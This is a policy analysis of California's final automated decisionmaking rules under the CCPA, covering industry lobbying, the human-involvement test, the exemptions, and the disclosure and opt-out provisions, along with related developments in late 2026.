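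Urban told the worker and consumer groups, "we hear you and we are listening". She said the rules had ended up in a place that "isn't exactly what I would like", described them as a floor, and promised to watch how they worked in practice. After the vote she added that regulations are easier to change than statutes, which gave the coalition some hope of stronger rules later. On the business side, Daylami had already rejected a "fix-it later approach", arguing that it would not undo the harm to businesses in the meantime.

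### Newsom's letter and the charge of lobbying

Governor Newsom applied the most prominent outside pressure. In an April 2025 letter, which TechNet quoted to the board, he warned that the regulations "could create significant unintended consequences and impose substantial costs" and threaten California's lead in technology. TechNet said the agency showed "apparent disregard" for the letter when it refused to make further changes in July, and CalChamber also said the agency had not heeded his suggestions.

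Chamber of Progress, another technology industry group, disagreed with them on this point. It also wanted a delay, but it thanked the agency for taking seriously Newsom's call to narrow the rules. The timing supports this view, since the board ordered the main cuts the same month Newsom wrote.

EPIC saw those cuts as giving in to industry. John Davisson, its director of litigation, told the board it was "dropping the ball" and should "reject industry pressure to deliver less than what Californians deserve". Gordon blamed the cuts on "successive rounds of lobbying". Davisson said EPIC had planned a report recommending best practices based on the agency's earlier risk assessment rules, but had to devote much of it to explaining why the weaker version was inadequate.

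The agency cited business comments as reasons for its changes, which is good evidence that industry influenced the text. It is harder to show that lobbying alone caused the changes, because Mactaggart and Worthe had their own objections to the broad draft. Public comments are also supposed to influence a rulemaking, so EPIC's stronger complaint is that the agency responded much more to businesses' comments than to the other side's.

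### Business groups divide over the final text

By July the business groups no longer agreed. The California Hispanic Chambers of Commerce, which represents 130 Latino and other diverse chambers and business associations, supported the new definition of ADMT and the removal of AI and behavioral advertising from the rules. Edwin Lombard, speaking for the California African American Chamber of Commerce and other Black business groups, supported the same changes and called the revised rules "a reasonable middle ground". CalChamber, TechNet and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group still wanted the board to stop or delay the rules.

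The one remaining request from the Hispanic and Black chambers was a single compliance date for ADMT, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits, which they said would relieve small businesses in a difficult economy. TechNet wanted 24 months to comply with every new provision, while CalChamber said it would accept January 1, 2027 as the earliest date for all of them.

The agency kept separate compliance dates. Businesses have until December 31, 2027, a year after the ADMT duties begin, to assess risky practices that were already under way when the rules took effect. The audit requirement phases in over three years according to a company's revenue. However, staff chose April 1 as the common annual filing date for audit certifications and risk assessment information. A single compliance date would simplify planning, but an early one would take away the extra time the phase-in gives smaller companies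 to prepare for audits, the most expensive part of the original package.

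## Which decisions count as automated and what people can do about them

Most of what a person can do under the ADMT rules depends on whether a human took a real part in the decision. The May 2025 revision narrowed the rules to software that replaces or substantially replaces human decisionmaking, meaning that the business decides without human involvement. Before that, the proposed rules also covered software that "substantially facilitated" a human's decision by serving as a "key factor" in it.

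The May 2025 text, as quoted by EPIC, sets three requirements for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the software's output, analyze it together with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If any requirement is not met, the business is using ADMT, even if an employee signed off on the result.

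The final rules replaced a test of how much the software influenced a decision with a test of what the human reviewer did. Suppose a large property company buys a score for every rental applicant, and its leasing agents rely mainly on that score. The 2024 draft would have required the company to tell applicants about the software. Under the final rules, the company has no obligations to them if its agents understand the score, read the rest of the application and are free to disagree with the score, even if they follow it every time.

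The old wording, "key factor," also had a weakness. Gedye, Schwartz and Brookman (2025) wrote in *Comments of Consumer Reports* that they had criticized it as ambiguous and had expected companies to read it narrowly. The new test is easier for an honest business to apply, but it leaves out many tools that strongly influence decisions. EPIC wanted the rules to cover any system that assists or replaces a human.

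### The insurer's 1.2 seconds

In the best-known objection to the new definition, Samantha Gordon of TechEquity told the board about a health insurer that used software to analyze claims (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2025, transcript of July 24 meeting). Its doctors were supposed to review each claim before the company approved or denied payment, but they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each one. Gordon assumed that companies would consider such a system exempt because a doctor had reviewed the claim.

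The figure comes from a 2023 ProPublica investigation of the insurer Cigna. As Gedye and colleagues summarize it, Cigna's system let doctors reject claims without opening the patient's file. At 1.2 seconds per claim, a doctor could process 3,000 an hour.

Cigna's review process would probably fail the human involvement test. The doctors presumably understood the software's output and had the authority to overrule it. But a patient's file is plainly relevant to whether a treatment was medically necessary, and a doctor who never opens it has not reviewed the relevant information. The software would therefore count as technology that substantially replaced a human decision.

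The example is also a poor fit for the ADMT rules because they would probably not help the patients even if the software had decided every claim alone. The CCPA exempts health information that insurers hold under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, and medical information governed by California's confidentiality statute. The agency had also removed insurance from the list of significant decisions. Healthcare is still on the list, but refusing to pay for a treatment is not clearly the same as refusing to provide it.

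The rules have no comparable exemption for hiring. If a recruiter at the retail chain rejected résumés in batches without opening them, the chain would still have to give applicants the notice and the explanation.

Even a more careful reviewer may defer to the system. EPIC cited research showing that people rely more on algorithms as tasks get harder, and Gedye and colleagues cited work suggesting that people defer to a system even when they suspect it is malfunctioning. A recruiter who reads each résumé for a minute and then accepts the score satisfies all three parts of the test.

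Gedye and colleagues gave two examples of why that matters. Journalists found that a hiring tool from Retorio changed its assessment of an applicant who put on glasses or a headscarf, or who had a bookshelf in the background. Another tool, Curious Thing, gave high scores for English proficiency to someone who answered only in German. An employer could use either tool without telling applicants, as long as a qualified manager properly reviewed its recommendations.

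Workplace pressure can also weaken a reviewer's authority. A second ProPublica investigation found that Cigna tracked its doctors' productivity on a dashboard and warned at least one that she would lose her job if she did not work faster. The three-part test does not set a minimum review time or limit quotas. To challenge such a system, the agency would have to show that reviewers had too little time to analyze the information or could not change the outcome in practice.

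### Businesses that judge their own coverage

EPIC accepted that the agency seems to have written the test to prevent rubber-stamping, but warned that each business applies the test to itself. A business that decides its reviewers meet the test sends no pre-use notice, gives no explanations, and does no risk assessment unless something else requires one. An applicant has no reason to suspect that software affected the decision, and the agency has no filing to check.

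Swati Chintala of TechEquity warned in May that an employer could "self-certify itself out of coverage", according to Privacy Daily's *Calif. Privacy Agency Provides 'More Time to Digest' Revised ADMT Draft*. The labor and civil society coalition said in EPIC's *Coalition Comment to the CPPA on Rulemaking* (2025) that the definition created "a self-regulation regime" for employers.

EPIC pointed to New York City, where Local Law 144 regulates automated hiring tools that "substantially assist" an employer. A tool meets that standard if its output is the only factor in a decision, is the most important factor, or overrides conclusions based on other factors. EPIC said that employers in effect decide for themselves whether the law applies, and that officials have trouble identifying those that should comply but don't.

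This is good evidence that self-assessment is hard to police, but weaker evidence for returning to the 2024 definition. New York's law already covers some tools that only advise a human. Under the 2024 definition, businesses would also have judged for themselves whether a score was a "key factor", and the coalition acknowledged that earlier drafts had the same problem. Requiring businesses to report tools they consider exempt would address that problem more directly.

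Agency staff discussed how far to trust businesses in the context of risk assessments. In the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Reporter's Transcript of Proceedings* (2025) for May 1, board member Brandie Nonnecke worried that companies were "writing the exam by which they're graded". Neelofer Shaikh, an agency attorney, replied that staff assumed businesses would act in good faith, and that the enforcement division could demand their reports and take action against violators. That answer is less reassuring about businesses that decide they have nothing to file.

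### Where the 90 percent figure comes from

Gordon also told the board that, by the agency's account, the weaker definitions exempted "a reportedly 90 percent" of the businesses it oversees. The number goes back to the May 1 meeting, where Lisa Kim, the agency's senior privacy counsel, estimated that "at most" about 10 percent of firms subject to the CCPA would have to comply with the ADMT rules. She called the estimate preliminary and said staff had not had much time for the analysis.

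Gordon had the number right but gave only part of the explanation. Kim attributed the drop to the new definition of ADMT, the decision to regulate only significant decisions, and the removal of behavioral advertising. The original assessment had considered scenarios in which 25, 50 or 100 percent of firms were subject to the ADMT rules, which Kim said made sense when behavioral advertising was included. Far more companies target ads than let software decide whom to hire, so the advertising change may explain much of the drop. Kim did not give a separate figure for the new definition.

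The 90 percent also includes firms that never used software for significant decisions, and every firm in the 90 percent remains subject to the rest of the CCPA. The agency estimated that the rules as a whole affect 52,326 businesses. If that is right, the other 10 percent, or about 5,200 businesses, would have ADMT duties.

The coalition argued that the share of workers protected would be even lower than 10 percent, because a firm may use ADMT on only some of its employees. That does not follow, because large employers are probably more likely to automate such decisions, so a tenth of firms could employ much more than a tenth of the workforce.

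Urban interrupted Kim to ask, "10% of what firms?", and later called the estimate a surprise, though not necessarily a good or bad one. Jeffrey Worthe was comfortable with it, saying the board could include more businesses later and that he would "rather start at a lower place than at a higher one".

### What people can find out

Consumer and labor groups said the May revision had made the ADMT rules less useful even where they apply. The table compares the provisions these groups most wanted restored with the adopted rules.

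| Subject | Earlier draft | Adopted rules |
|---|---|---|
| After an adverse decision | Business reminds the person of the right to an explanation within 15 business days | No reminder |
| Explanation on request | Includes the software's output about the person | Covers how the software produced the output and how the business used it |
| Trade secrets | No exemption from the notice or explanation | Business may withhold them |
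| Physical or biological profiling, such as face analysis | Business must check that it works and does not discriminate | Separate requirement deleted |
| Opt-out exceptions for hiring and assigning work | Business must first evaluate the tool and adopt safeguards | Tool must work and not unlawfully discriminate, but no set evaluation |

The reminder may be the most serious loss. Gedye and colleagues argued that it would have reached people when they most wanted an explanation, such as after losing a job or being refused an apartment. A tenant who learned quickly that the software had used faulty information might have persuaded the landlord to reconsider. They also said the reminder would be cheap, because a business could automate it and send everyone the same text.

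Many people won't ask for an explanation unless reminded. In a 2024 national Consumer Reports survey, 54 percent of respondents did not know whether a law governed how companies use personal data. Another 25 percent thought there was one but did not know if it was state or federal.

The EPIC coalition letter gave the example of a fast food worker who would have to "magically divine" that an algorithm was used to fire them. The example overlooks the pre-use notice, which should tell workers in advance that their employer uses software for such decisions. But the employer may put that notice in a general privacy notice that the worker received years earlier. Urban raised a similar concern in May, saying that a combined notice had to be "truly available to the consumer" and that important information should not be buried in text.

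The coalition also objected that an employer no longer has to disclose the software's output. A rejected applicant might learn how the software scores people without learning her own score, which would make a mistake harder to spot. Gedye and colleagues welcomed, however, a clarification that businesses must disclose the outcome of the decision.

On trade secrets, they argued that the pre-use notice never required a company to reveal its code. The notice has to explain how the tool uses personal information, which categories of that information affect the output, and what type of output the tool produces. They expected vendors to share the same information with potential clients in a sales pitch. If they are right, the trade secret exemption should rarely apply, because facts a company shares freely are not secrets. But companies may claim it anyway, and the person asking would have no way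 to tell whether the claim is valid. Staff maintained that a business must still provide the required information when it withholds a trade secret.

The deleted testing requirement applied to technology that identifies or profiles people by their physical or biological characteristics. Gedye and colleagues cited the Federal Trade Commission's 2023 action banning the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its stores, where employees acting on false matches had followed and searched customers. They also cited 14 Uber couriers who told *Wired* that the company's identity check had failed to recognize their faces. Discrimination laws still apply to such systems, but the deleted requirement would have made businesses test for problems before someone complained.

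Consumer groups did win one improvement. The pre-use notice must now explain what happens after a consumer opts out, which Consumer Reports had specifically requested. This is consistent with the coalition's complaint that the agency had adopted none of the coalition's recommendations, because Consumer Reports did not sign the coalition's letter.

### Opting out and appealing

A business that lets people appeal a decision to a human does not have to offer an opt-out. Kristen Anderson, an agency attorney, told the board in May that the person handling the appeal must meet the same standard as a reviewer whose involvement means the rules don't apply to a tool. A business can therefore have a qualified person review every decision or, usually for less money, let the software decide and provide that person only when someone appeals.

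Someone who opts out can avoid the automated decision entirely, while someone who appeals may already have lost a job or an apartment. Vincent Cortez of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research organization, told the board in July that "a human appeal process alone is not enough". One advantage of an appeal is that it gives a reviewer a specific decision to correct.

Employers have further exceptions for hiring, assigning work and setting pay. The coalition found it hard to imagine an employer that would not use them, since any employer could declare that its tool qualified. Mactaggart, by contrast, thought the May draft was too demanding because it required a business to "ensure" that its tool worked as intended and did not discriminate. He asked how a small business could verify software it had bought off the shelf. He also feared that gig companies would have to collect data on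 their workers' race to check for bias.

Urban answered, "You don't get to discriminate, even if you're a small business." Philip Laird, the general counsel, added that only businesses wanting the exception had to meet the condition. That is a fair reply, but Mactaggart had identified a real difficulty, because it is hard to check a tool for racial bias without information about race, and a privacy agency has good reason not to encourage companies to collect it.

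Several rideshare drivers told the board in July that apps had deactivated them with little or no human review. Ivan Olivo, who drives for Uber and Lyft, said a false accusation could get a driver removed without a real investigation. If software alone makes that decision, the narrower definition still covers it and the exceptions for hiring, assigning work and setting pay do not apply, so the driver should get an opt-out or an appeal. But the rules no longer treat assigning rides to independent contractors as a significant decision.

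EPIC also criticized the final rules for covering only decisions about the "provision or denial" of housing, healthcare and other important services, when the 2024 draft had covered decisions about "access to" them. EPIC said a business could use software to set a rent so high that many people could not afford the apartment, without technically denying it to anyone.

### Objections from banks and technology companies

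Business groups argued that even the narrower definition covered too much. Jason Lane of the California Bankers Association told the board in July that the rules had eliminated exemptions for fraud detection. The agency had answered the association's written comments by saying the new definition focused on decisions without human involvement. Lane replied that fraud tools operate without humans "by design" because they must block a suspicious payment immediately.

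He was right that the agency's answer did not address his point. If a bank's software blocks a transfer at two in the morning, nobody has reviewed the decision. But the bank may not face the consequences he described. The CCPA exempts personal information governed by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial privacy law, which covers much of what banks know about their customers. The ADMT rules also let businesses withhold information that would compromise fraud prevention. Where the rules do apply, a bank that offers an appeal does not have to let customers opt out of fraud screening. Handling those appeals would still cost money, and an explicit exemption would have been clearer.

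TechNet objected that the definition of "significant decision" still included software for routine work assignments, and that the definition of financial services might cover most digital payments. TechNet thought the rules should not cover work assignments at all, while the coalition thought the opt-out exception left employees with too little protection. An employer that qualifies for the exception must still give notice of the software and explain its decisions on request, but does not have to let employees opt out of its use.

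### "To the bone" and "a floor"

Some board members had doubts about how far the agency had gone in favoring businesses. On May 1, Urban said the staff's revisions, such as the one to the definition of significant decisions, favored businesses more than the board's April guidance had required. "We've really cut to the bone," she said, referring to what the statute required and the relative value to businesses and residents.

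Privacy Daily reported this as a concern that the changes might have come at consumers' expense. The California Privacy Protection Agency transcript supports that reading, but much of Urban's speech was about delays to cybersecurity audits. She also said she would support publishing the text for comment. Drew Liebert wondered if the board had been "too open-minded" and hoped it had not gone too far. Shaikh had reminded members that they could restore the deleted provisions on profiling and training, but they voted 5-0 to move forward without them.

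In July, Urban told disappointed advocates, "This is a floor," and asked the board to be ready to address harms the rules had missed. Liebert also called the rules a floor and said the agency had both the authority and the duty to improve them.

The agency's ability to keep that promise depends partly on what it learns. Shaikh said in May that annual filings would show which activities led businesses to conduct risk assessments. But a company that treats its hiring software as exempt because a recruiter makes the final decision may not appear in those filings. The agency would have to learn of it through complaints, investigations or outside research.

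### The rules in late 2026

The agency's next formal rulemaking concerns a different kind of opt-out, opt-out preference signals, which people can send automatically through a browser. The comment period opened on December 4, 2026 (CalPrivacy, 2026). Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026), a business that receives a signal must treat it as a request not to sell or share the person's information. The signal provisions do not address what counts as human involvement in a decision.

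The California Privacy Protection Agency's meeting materials for November 5, 2026, also list preliminary work on "notices and disclosures", during which advocates could ask for the reminder again. Any change would come after the ADMT duties begin on January 1, 2027.

Colorado's law on automated decisions, SB 26-189, takes effect the same day. It replaced a broader law, SB 24-205, that never took effect (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). SB 24-205 covered AI systems that were a "substantial factor" in an important decision, a test close to the "key factor" test California abandoned.

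Zweifel-Keegan calls the two states' current thresholds "vastly different". One reason is that California's rules apply only to businesses the CCPA covers, so many automated systems fall outside them whether or not a human is involved. For instance, a landlord who lets software reject tenants may have no ADMT duties in California because the business is too small.
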